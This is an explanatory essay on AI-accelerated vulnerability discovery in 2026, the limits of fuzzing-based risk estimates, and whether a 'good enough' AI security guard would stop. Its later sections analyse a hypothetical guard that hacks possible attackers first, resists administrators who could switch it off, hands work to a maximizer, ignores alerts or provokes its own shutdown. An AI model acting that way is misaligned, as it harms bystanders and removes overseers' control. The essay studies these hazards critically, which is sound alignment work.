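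When attackers and defenders find more of the same flaws, a defender who fixes flaws quickly benefits, because each fix is more likely to disable an exploit that an attacker already has. RAND's figure of 5.7 percent a year may therefore greatly understate how fast a stockpile of exploits now loses its value. But a defender who fixes flaws slowly is worse off, because an attacker is more likely to find a flaw before the defender fixes it.

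Overlap between the flaws two models find also doesn't prove that few flaws remain. Similar models may find the same flaws because they have the same strengths, and both may miss thousands of others.

### Finding outpaces fixing

Attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender has found but not fixed. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April, gives companies and open-source developers access to Mythos to search critical software. By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings but, as VulnCheck points out, had marked only 217 as fixed. In eight weeks, it had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

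Comparing the 217 recorded fixes with 37,966 exaggerates the problem, because the larger number counts candidates generated by a model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's ledger listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed, about 23 for every recorded fix, although VulnCheck suspects that a bug in the ledger inflates the number disclosed.

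The ledger also misses some fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed 629 fixes by the end of November. That is still only one for every eight flaws disclosed. The same article reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where it doesn't have to wait for anyone else.

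Fixing flaws takes far more human work than searching for them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's April fixes. The Arizona State team found flaws faster than it could report them, because a useful report includes detailed research and a proposed fix. Within two years, reports to the Linux kernel's maintainers rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. In November, the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes stopped reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains because he could not keep up with the volume of AI-generated changes.

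In *It's a new world for Bugzilla*, Dave Miller, writing as justdave (2026), describes the same problem at Bugzilla, a program for tracking bugs. Its developers kept delaying a release so that it would include a fix for every security bug they knew about, but new reports kept arriving, most of them from AI agents. The delay kept fixes for critical bugs from users. The developers finally realized that they would never release the software this way, so they set a cut-off and planned another release a few weeks later. Miller thinks there may never be another release without a large number of security fixes, and says he can "only dream" that the reports will run out.

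The organizations that install fixes have their own backlog. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and 974 in September. According to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026), Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help fix the bugs that Mythos had found. A hospital cannot hire contractors on that scale.

Hurried fixes can do damage too. Within about a week in November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Hendrix and Faler cite press coverage suggesting, though not proving, that the rush to install fixes was breaking things. A badly tested fix could stop a hospital's equipment from working, just as an attack could.

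Yet waiting to install a fix has become more dangerous, because attackers can learn from a published fix what was wrong with the old version. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has seen signs that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 can turn Firefox fixes into attacks on older versions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits that give an intruder greater privileges. A fix therefore helps users who install it quickly but may put the rest in more danger, as Rescorla feared in 2005.

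### Old code and new code

Many of the flaws that AI found in 2026 were very old. In Firefox, Mythos found one flaw that had been there for 15 years and another that had been there for 20. Fuzzers and human experts had missed them, so a large backlog had built up before a tool was good enough to find them. A backlog like this can run out. WeLiveSecurity suggests that AI could eventually work through all existing software, after which only better models would find anything new in it.

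New code adds flaws in the meantime. In the OpenBSD study, 38 percent of the reported flaws were introduced after the study period began. Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google estimated in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, and argued that developers should therefore concentrate on making new code safe. As Android's developers moved new work to programming languages that prevent most memory errors, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, even though much of the old code stayed in place.

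If developers keep adding flaws at a steady rate, the number present at any time settles at

flaws added per year × average years each one survives

Suppose developers add 100 flaws a year and each survives for an average of three years. The software then contains about 300 flaws. If better searching and faster fixes cut that average to one month, it contains about eight. The number never reaches zero, but it stays small as long as the defender keeps up the work.

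Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox for flaws as developers submit it. A flaw caught before release never reaches users, so they don't have to rush to install a fix.

The formula is less reassuring for flaws that current tools can't find. These survive, as the 20-year-old bug in Firefox did, and accumulate until a better tool arrives. Every large improvement in AI could bring another month like April 2026. Defenders would have to be ready for a sudden rise in work without knowing when it would come, and an attacker who got the better model first would be the only one able to find the accumulated flaws.

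The software that defenders protect is changing too. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers are already exploiting flaws in AI agents and in the tools companies use to build and run models. A hospital that installs an AI guard adds this kind of code to its own network.

### The few flaws that attackers use

Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. VulnCheck estimates the share at about 1.4 percent and says it has stayed steady as the total has grown. The share seems to be similar for flaws found with AI. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent. They had also exploited two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic by November.

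Attacks have not grown as fast as discoveries, which is somewhat reassuring for defenders. In the first half of 2026, about 200 CVEs came under attack within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as before, though the total number of CVEs was growing quickly. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 28.9 percent in 2025 to 23.4 percent, which could mean that defenders are finding more flaws first. But the median time from publication to confirmed exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80, so defenders have less time to install fixes.

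Even if attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, the number they exploit rises as more flaws are recorded. At 1.4 percent, they would exploit about 670 of the 48,150 flaws recorded in 2025, but about 1,400 of 100,000. The percentage is also uncertain. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, partly because the recorded total depends on how many organizations can issue CVE numbers. Many flaws recorded in 2026 are so new that attackers may not have exploited them yet. The count of exploited flaws also leaves out flaws used only in attacks that nobody has noticed, including any that only the attacker knows about.

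The figure doesn't show that the other 98.6 percent are harmless either. Some are too minor to be useful, but others may have gone unused because defenders fixed them in time or because attackers had easier options. AI may also be finding more of the dangerous kind. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysis found AI-discovered flaws more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. If defenders fixed only the flaws attackers now prefer, attackers could switch to others. Attackers use so few of the available flaws that the supply might have to shrink a great deal before they ran short.

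Somebody else has already found and fixed many of the flaws that matter to the hospital. In the first week of September 2026, decoy computers were still recording attempts to exploit flaws published in 2017 and 2018. Even if software makers found every flaw in their products, the hospital would remain exposed to these attacks until it installed the fixes.

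## Whether a defender can know it has done enough

A hospital that has installed every available fix still has to judge whether it is safe enough. Its guard should stop adding protection once the yearly chance of a breach is 1 in 1,000 or less, but it can only infer that chance from tests and past attacks. These can show that a certain kind of attacker will probably fail, but they are much weaker evidence about attackers who search for weaknesses in a different way.

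### What breach-free years show

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a breach proves a system was insecure, but no observation can prove a system is secure, because a breach may still come. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't show that the password is safe, and no number of further quiet years could refute someone who insists that an attacker will eventually guess it.

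Defences therefore tend to accumulate, since a new attack can give the hospital a reason to add a measure, but no observation can prove that a measure is unnecessary. Suppose an adviser tells the hospital that it can't be secure unless staff change their passwords every month. To refute this, the hospital would need an example of a secure system whose users change their passwords less often, but it can never establish that any system is secure.

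An adviser could make the weaker claim that changing passwords monthly improves security. The hospital could test this by comparing staff who change their passwords with staff who don't. If it found no difference, the adviser could still reply that the measure might be like a lifeboat, which makes no difference until the ship sinks, or that attackers that month might have had an easier way in. The adviser could also say that the attack might be too rare to show up, since an attack that hits one user in a million each year would take millions of users and several years to measure.

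The accumulated rules can become impossible to follow. Herley cites a calculation that someone with a different random 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. A guard that can add measures but never drop them would similarly overburden the hospital's staff. It would gradually come to behave like a maximizer, even though its target has a limit.

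Herley's argument is strongest against claims with no time limit. The hospital's target covers a single year, so evidence can bear on it. If the yearly chance of a breach is *p*, the chance of *m* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ᵐ, so the hospital would need about 3,000 breach-free years to be 95 percent confident that *p* is no more than 1 in 1,000. Three thousand similar hospitals could supply these in one year if they had the same defences, faced the same attackers and noticed every breach, but the result would apply only to that year's attackers.

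Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, the hospital could claim that when someone steals a doctor's password, a phone code stops the thief from logging in. It could then give testers some real passwords. If they got in as often with the codes on as with them off, the claim would be false and the hospital could drop the codes. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague to test, because anyone can explain away a failed prediction by saying the attackers weren't motivated enough.

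### Estimating what a search has missed

Software testing produces evidence much faster than waiting for breaches, but testers also need to know when to stop. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Marcel Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided, mostly from experience.

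Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, takes an alternative approach from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest and finds many species only once has probably missed many more, but few are likely to be missing if almost every species has turned up repeatedly. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species.

The Good-Turing estimator turns this idea into a number. If *n* tests have revealed *f* behaviours exactly once each, the chance that the next test reveals a new behaviour is about

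*f* / *n*

For example, if 10,000 tests have revealed five behaviours once each, the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

To see why this works, suppose behaviour *i* occurs in any one test with probability *p*ᵢ. The chance that it occurs exactly once in *n* tests is *n* × *p*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all behaviours gives the expected value of *f*, and dividing by *n* leaves

E[*f*] / *n* = Σ *p*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

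Each term on the right is the chance that the first *n* − 1 tests miss a behaviour and test *n* reveals it. The sum is therefore the chance that test *n* reveals a new behaviour, which is almost the same as the chance for test *n* + 1. The tester doesn't need to know how many behaviours exist or how likely each one is.

Böhme ran a popular fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had taken only 95 paths exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. A tester who went by the time since the last discovery would have concluded that the chance had risen, because that time was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second.

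A related formula estimates that about *f*²/(2*g*) behaviours are still missing, where *g* is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours *g* was 70, so the estimate was about 1,430 missing paths, or roughly 6,370 in total with the 4,944 already found. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was probably almost 1,000 too high.

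The fuzzer caused no crashes all week. Most new paths are harmless, so *f*/*n* is an upper limit on the chance that the next input triggers a flaw the tester could detect.

### From one input to a year of attacks

An attacker can try so many inputs that even a chance of 8 in 10 million matters. An attacker who ran as many more inputs as Böhme ran in the first 24 hours could expect to find up to 95 new paths, any of which might contain a flaw.

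An attacker who tries *a* inputs can expect to find at most about *a* × *f*/*n* new behaviours. When *f* is zero, Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, count it as one, because the chance of a discovery is never really zero. The lowest limit a defender can claim is therefore *a*/*n*, and to bring that down to 1 in 1,000, the defender has to run 1,000 times as many tests as the attacker will. This is very cautious, since it treats every new behaviour as a dangerous flaw. But it gives the defender a definite amount of work, which grows in proportion to the attacker's effort, as it does under Anderson's law.

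The estimate can also be badly wrong. The formula assumes that the tester picks every input in the same way, but most modern fuzzers learn from earlier results and become more likely to find a given flaw as they go. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators greatly underestimate the risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who trusted those estimates might stop the search when it needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

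Lee and Böhme found the opposite error when the fuzzer doesn't learn. One test can run through many connected pieces of code, and the usual method counts each piece as a separate discovery. In their example, the first test runs through 23 pieces, so the formula gives a "probability" of 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that run through at least one piece seen only once. In one experiment with the database program SQLite, a tester who wanted the chance of a discovery below 1 in 1,000 should have stopped after about 6 minutes. Using the new method, the tester would have stopped after 7 minutes, compared with almost 6 hours using the old one.

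The chance of a discovery is still hard to estimate for fuzzers that learn. In Lee and Böhme's tests, one method underestimated it at least a hundredfold for every program, while two others overestimated it by an average of ten to a hundred times. A defender that relied on one of these estimates could stop far too early or keep searching long after it had done enough.

### Fishing in a murky lake

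Even a perfect estimate would cover only what the tester's method can find. Böhme says the estimate applies to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and use a fuzzer that is no more efficient. A phone app might have a flaw that appears only when the battery is low, and a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find it. A fuzzer can also trigger a flaw without detecting it, for example if an input gives a user extra privileges but doesn't crash the program.

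Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with a particular four-byte sequence. A random input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching it, so after 125 million random inputs a tester would most likely still not have passed this check. The tester would have seen the same few kinds of rejection many times and no behaviour just once, so the estimated chance of finding anything new would be close to zero. But an attacker who had read the source code would supply the right four bytes on the first attempt, and almost everything the program does after the check would be untested.

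Saxe compares the search for flaws to fishing in a murky lake, an image he credits from memory to the security researcher Halvar Flake. If people stop catching fish, the lake may be empty, or they may need a different rod, a net or an underwater drone. Defenders can use the Good-Turing estimator to estimate roughly how likely they are to find a new flaw with the same method, but not what a different method would find. The students who searched the Linux kernel found hundreds more flaws each time they changed their method.

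The searcher's own opinion of whether anything is left to find can be just as misleading. When a researcher at Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against simplified versions of the AES cipher, Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and don't try. After a few more such messages and about a billion tokens of output, Claude had an attack on the seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A defender that reports an exhaustive search may also have given up too early.

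### Defences that passed their tests

KataGo, a program that plays Go much better than any human, learned by playing millions of games against itself, so it had passed an enormous number of tests. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, and this attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won without playing Go well. In its most effective attack, it lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to detect the danger in time. Human experts could learn this attack and use it without a computer's help.

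In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. One trained the program on hand-made positions that showed the trick. Another repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained the program to beat it. The third used a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which mostly found new versions of the same trick.

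The repeated training resembles a natural stopping rule, which is to keep improving until the latest attacker loses. It failed because learning to beat one attacker did not prepare the program for the next. This problem is more serious for an AI guard than for ordinary software, because programmers can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but nobody knows how to remove a flaw from a neural network so precisely. If the guard has a weakness like KataGo's, passing last month's tests may be little evidence that it can withstand next month's attacks.

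HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

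The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK depends on. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would allow an attack, but they hadn't determined whether this was possible. One of the AI agents dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

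Nobody had put HAWK into use, so the competition worked as NIST intended. The larger versions also remained impractical to attack, because their longer keys left enough margin even though the designers had not foreseen the symmetry. Cryptographers can build in such a margin because they can measure it by counting the steps the best known attack would take. The hospital has no comparable way to measure how close its network is to being breached.

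A defence can fail suddenly when newer models attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, but GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12 of its runs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). A hospital that owned this network and tested it only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen no sign that it was vulnerable.

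A dozen failed attacks would be weak evidence even about the model that made them. If a model fails in all 12 attempts, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that its chance of success is below about 22 percent. More runs would give a tighter estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would not show how GPT-6 Astra would do.

However, GPT-6.2 Astra had a head start and no security team to evade. Thesis9 reports that its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A security team with a 1 percent chance of noticing the intruder each minute would have caught about 96 percent of attacks lasting that long. The result is therefore strong evidence that a network can pass its tests against one model and fail against the next, but weaker evidence that a well-monitored hospital would be breached.

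### Planning for the wrong attacker

One response to such surprises is to assume the worst about attackers. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, tested how this affects an automated defender. In their simulated network of 50 computers, a ransomware attacker won if it took over more than 80 percent of the machines. They trained one defender against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and those next to them, and another against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. They then ran 500 trials in each setting.

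The defender trained for the worst case did worse on average. It spent about 42 percent of its moves resetting computers to a clean state, the action with the highest penalty, compared with 33 percent for the other defender, and it never chose to do nothing. In a hospital, a defender like this would often interrupt doctors' work to deal with false alarms. Galinkin and colleagues cite surveys in which between 20 and 32 percent of security alerts were false.

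Part of the problem was that the defender lost so often in training against an all-seeing attacker that it learned to limit its losses instead of finding a way to win. Longer training made this worse. A defender that could calculate the best possible strategy against that attacker would not have this problem, although it could still waste effort on weaker attackers. The experiment therefore shows that more pessimistic training can produce a less effective defender, but not that planning for the worst is always a mistake.

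Galinkin and colleagues also describe a way to exploit a satisficing defender. In part of their analysis, the defender acts only when it estimates that the chance of an intruder being present is above a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it, then launch the ransomware when one more move might trigger a response. The hospital would therefore have to keep its defender's threshold secret or vary it.

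Underestimating attackers can be much worse. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can switch between routes into a network. In one example, a first attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time on route A and 70 percent on route B, while a second attempt on route A succeeds 60 percent of the time. An attacker who stays on route A gets in within two attempts 92 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for one who switches to route B after a failure.

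The difference is small here, but it can be far larger when each route has several layers. A "greedy" attacker always takes the most promising next step. Ling and colleagues proved that if a defence is designed for a greedy attacker and the real one plans further ahead, there is no limit to how badly the defence can do. For example, a hospital that expected greedy attackers might put its strongest protection behind an easy first login and neglect a route that starts with a harder one.

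Galinkin's pessimistic defender overestimated what the attacker knew, while a defence built for greedy attackers underestimates how far ahead they plan. A guard could avoid both mistakes by assuming that attackers have limited knowledge but respond cleverly to what they learn. Ling and colleagues show that a defender can efficiently calculate such an attacker's best response by scoring each route separately. Their model assumes that everyone knows the chance of success at each step, but the hospital would have to estimate those chances.

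### What a usable stopping rule would need

A stopping rule has to specify which attackers it covers and what evidence would be enough. For example, the hospital could let its guard stop adding protection once outside testers with the best AI model they can buy have failed in all 300 attempts on a copy of the network with the usual monitoring switched on. If the attempts are independent, the hospital could then be 95 percent confident that such an attack succeeds no more than about 1 percent of the time. If it expects one attack of this quality every ten years, a 1 percent success rate would meet its target of 1 in 1,000 a year.

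If a defender expects ten such attacks a year, it needs about 30,000 failed attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost an estimated $50. At that price, 300 attempts would cost $15,000 and 30,000 would cost $1.5 million. Failed attempts would probably cost more, because a model that doesn't get in keeps going until its budget runs out.

The testers must be free to change their methods, and the hospital should regularly bring in new testers. Otherwise the guard may learn to beat a particular team, as the Go programs learned to beat particular attackers. The testers should also record how far each attack gets, because a defender who sees attackers getting further with each new model has some warning before an attack succeeds. In the AI Security Institute's earlier, easier test, for example, Claude Mythos Preview usually failed to finish the attack but got through 22 of the 32 steps on average.

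The result also goes out of date, so the hospital should repeat the tests whenever a much better model comes out or its own network changes significantly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organizations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Between tests, the guard would only do upkeep, such as installing fixes and responding to alerts.

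The same tests can help the hospital find measures it no longer needs, which would give the guard a reason to drop measures as well as add them. The hospital can switch a measure off in the copy of the network and see whether attackers get any further. If the measure is a backup, the hospital should also switch off the defence in front of it, since otherwise the attackers might never reach the backup.

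No test can include an attacker whose tools the testers don't have, such as an intelligence service with a better private model. The hospital can allow for this by giving its testers an advantage, such as a stolen password or a map of the network. But it can't calculate how large an advantage would make up for a model nobody has seen, and a guard that prepares for too much may end up like Galinkin's pessimistic defender. The hospital's managers therefore have to choose which attackers the guard should be ready for, and accept that the guard may miss its target of 1 in 1,000 against the rest.

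## Whether an agent told to defend well enough would stop

Suppose the hospital's managers have chosen which attackers to prepare for, and tests show that the yearly chance of a breach has fallen to 1 in 1,000. Whether the guard stops depends on how its designers turned "well enough" into a rule for choosing actions. Some obvious rules would keep it working forever, and could lead it to attack people who have not yet attacked anyone.

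### Why a ceiling on the score is not enough

Like the AI that had to paint one car pink, a guard that scores 1 for a year without a breach and 0 otherwise can always raise its expected score by making success slightly more likely. More generally, according to LessWrong's entry on mild optimization, a maximizer will use all the energy it can get if there is always a slightly better plan that takes a little more energy.

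The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine with an even more clearly finite task, proving a single mathematical conjecture. As Turner (2022) recounts in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the machine would rationally turn the whole Earth into computers to raise its chance of finding the proof. It would do this because leaving people any resources would make success slightly less likely, not because it had any ill will towards them.

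The guard would keep trying to reduce the hospital's risk even as the gains shrink. Halving the risk from 1 in 1,000 adds 0.0005 to the expected score, and halving it again adds only 0.00025. A person would lose interest at some point because they have other things to do, but the guard's score depends only on the hospital's safety, so even a tiny gain justifies any amount of effort.

### Striking first

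A maximizer told to defend has a reason to disable possible attackers before they act. Suppose the guard thinks 200 groups might attack the hospital this year, and that each has a 1 in 200,000 chance of attacking successfully. Together they account for the whole risk of 1 in 1,000. If the guard wipes the computers of 100 groups, the risk falls to 1 in 2,000. Most of those groups would never have attacked, but the guard's score doesn't include harm to them.

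The same calculation applies to the hospital's own administrators. Any of them might steal records, and they can also switch the guard off, which would leave the hospital less protected for the rest of the year. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes self-preservation, resources and information as ways for an agent to increase its power to achieve its goals, and a guard has an unusually direct use for all three.

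Striking first can also backfire. A gang may retaliate, and the police may shut down a hospital that hacks strangers. If the guard expects this, leaving people alone may be the safer plan even by its own score. But the threat of retaliation deters a stronger guard less, and it doesn't deter a guard that expects nobody to find out.

The hospital could forbid the guard to touch other people's computers. A maximizer would then look for the most effective plan that the ban doesn't cover, such as paying a freelancer to do the hacking.

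### Accepting any good plan

A satisficing guard can stop at a 0.999 chance of success, but its rule doesn't require it to choose a mild plan, because an extreme plan with a 0.99999999 chance also meets the threshold.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that such an agent may not remain a satisficer. For any score *U*,

E[*U*, if a maximizer of *U* exists] ≥ E[*U*, if a satisficer of *U* exists]

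because the maximizer always takes the best option and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the satisficer has an acceptable plan, letting a maximizer carry it out is therefore acceptable too, and may be much easier. The hospital's guard could work through thousands of computers itself, or it could write a second program that minimizes breaches and give it all the passwords. The second program would not stop at 1 in 1,000. Armstrong allows one exception, which is when other agents penalize maximizers specifically.

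A reader of the post described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. An agent on a game show wants to win at least nine paperclips on average. A coin toss either gives it eight paperclips or sends it to a final, where the host offers it nine and then, if it refuses, ten. A satisficer would take the nine and average only 8.5, whereas a maximizer would wait for the ten and average nine, which meets the target.

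Other readers replied that an agent could decide on its whole strategy before the show, including refusing the nine, so it would not need to rewrite itself. That works, but in this game the agent behaves exactly as a maximizer would. It can behave differently when several strategies reach the target, because it can then choose a milder one. The harder a guard's target is to reach, the fewer such strategies it would have, and if the target is barely achievable it might have none.

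Another reply was that Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place. His satisficer considers only the average, so it would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages ten. An agent that gains nothing from paperclips beyond the ninth would reject that gamble. But that agent would still be a maximizer, with a capped score, and might count its paperclips over and over to be sure it had nine. The hospital's score of 0 or 1 is already capped, and leads to the same repeated checking.

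Requiring that the expected score never fall below the threshold again doesn't help either. As a comment under the post points out, the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, so that no new evidence could lower its expected score. A hospital guard with this rule, for example, would have a reason to stop reading its alerts.

By 2015 Armstrong thought the more serious problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. In his example, an agent can reach its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else, but it could also write an enormous Harry Potter story first, or send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese. All of these plans are equally acceptable under the satisficing rule as long as the agent presses the button. Exact ties for first place are rare for a maximizer, but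 a satisficer with an easy target may have millions of acceptable plans.

Which plan it takes then depends on how it searches. Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer, and a guard could likewise take the first acceptable plan on a list that starts with software fixes and phone codes. In a safety game, designers can leave out harmful moves, but a capable guard in a real network can invent its own. If no ordinary plan reaches the target, the guard will keep going down the list to less ordinary ones. The list therefore needs to end with the guard telling the staff that it has failed.

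### Whether a lower standard reduces the pull towards power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a reason to doubt that an agent that picks at random among acceptable outcomes is less dangerous than one that insists on the best. They use the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and later reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments. The table compares a maximizer with a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5.

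| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Chance that the maximizer survives | Chance that the satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

On average, each agent survives two thirds of the time. Lowering the standard doesn't change the average, because two of the three outcomes require survival and both agents choose outcomes only by their value. If 99 outcomes required staying switched on and one didn't, both agents would stay on 99 percent of the time.

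Turner and Tadepalli's general result applies to "retargetable" decision rules, where changing a setting such as the agent's goal can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to a larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has *n* distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger set, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger set. Gaining power usually makes more outcomes reachable, so most settings favour it. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Turner lists satisficers among the designs covered, along with quantilizers that treat every possible plan as equally likely.

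The result applies only to agents that can steer towards distant outcomes. Pursuing a randomly chosen goal is very different from acting at random. An early game-playing AI never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of reward could have sent it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods make agents more retargetable.

A count over all possible goals is also weak evidence about any particular goal, and the hospital doesn't pick its guard's goal at random. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish the tendency to seek power that arguments for an AI catastrophe rely on. The count matters less for the hospital's guard because the order itself gives it a reason to stay switched on. The hospital could count the year as a success whenever staff switch the guard off, but the guard could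 then meet its target by provoking them into switching it off.

### Quantilizers

Both of Armstrong's objections arise because a satisficer treats all acceptable plans alike, however strange they are. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent, the quantilizer, that also considers how unusual a plan is. It starts with a trusted source of actions, such as the hospital's security team, ranks the actions by expected score, and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.01, a guard could collect 1,000 plans like those the team would write and choose one of the top ten at random.

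Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the trusted source picks action *a*. The quantilizer picks it with probability

*Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q* if *a* is in the top fraction *q*, and 0 if it isn't

An action that falls across the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. No action is therefore more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the trusted source. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which may be unknown but is never negative. The expected harm is

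E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = E_D[*c*]/*q*

So on average, a quantilizer does at most 1/*q* times as much harm as its trusted source. If the security team's plans have a 1 in 100,000 chance of shutting down intensive care, a guard with *q* = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The guarantee holds even if the score leaves out intensive care.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee can achieve a higher expected score. If a rule made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the trusted source does, it would break the guarantee whenever that action was the only harmful one. Every action therefore has a maximum probability, and an agent maximizes its expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions their maximum until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

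MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains how this could answer Armstrong's first objection. Building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice, but it is a bizarre thing for the trusted source to do. If the security team would build a maximizer one time in a billion, a guard with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most one time in ten million. If nobody on the team would ever hack a suspect, neither would the guard. But the guard also can't choose a good defence that the team would never choose, which could be a serious handicap against a new kind of attack.

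Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. In Taylor's example, an AI decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share. Human traders might be equally likely to do either, so with *q* = 0.5 no single decision is more than twice as likely as theirs. But another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Some sequence of individually harmless trades could launch a dangerous AI, although human traders would almost never produce that sequence. Over *k* decisions, the limit on how much more likely the AI can make a sequence grows from 1/*q* to (1/*q*)ᵏ, and a hospital guard may make thousands of decisions a day.

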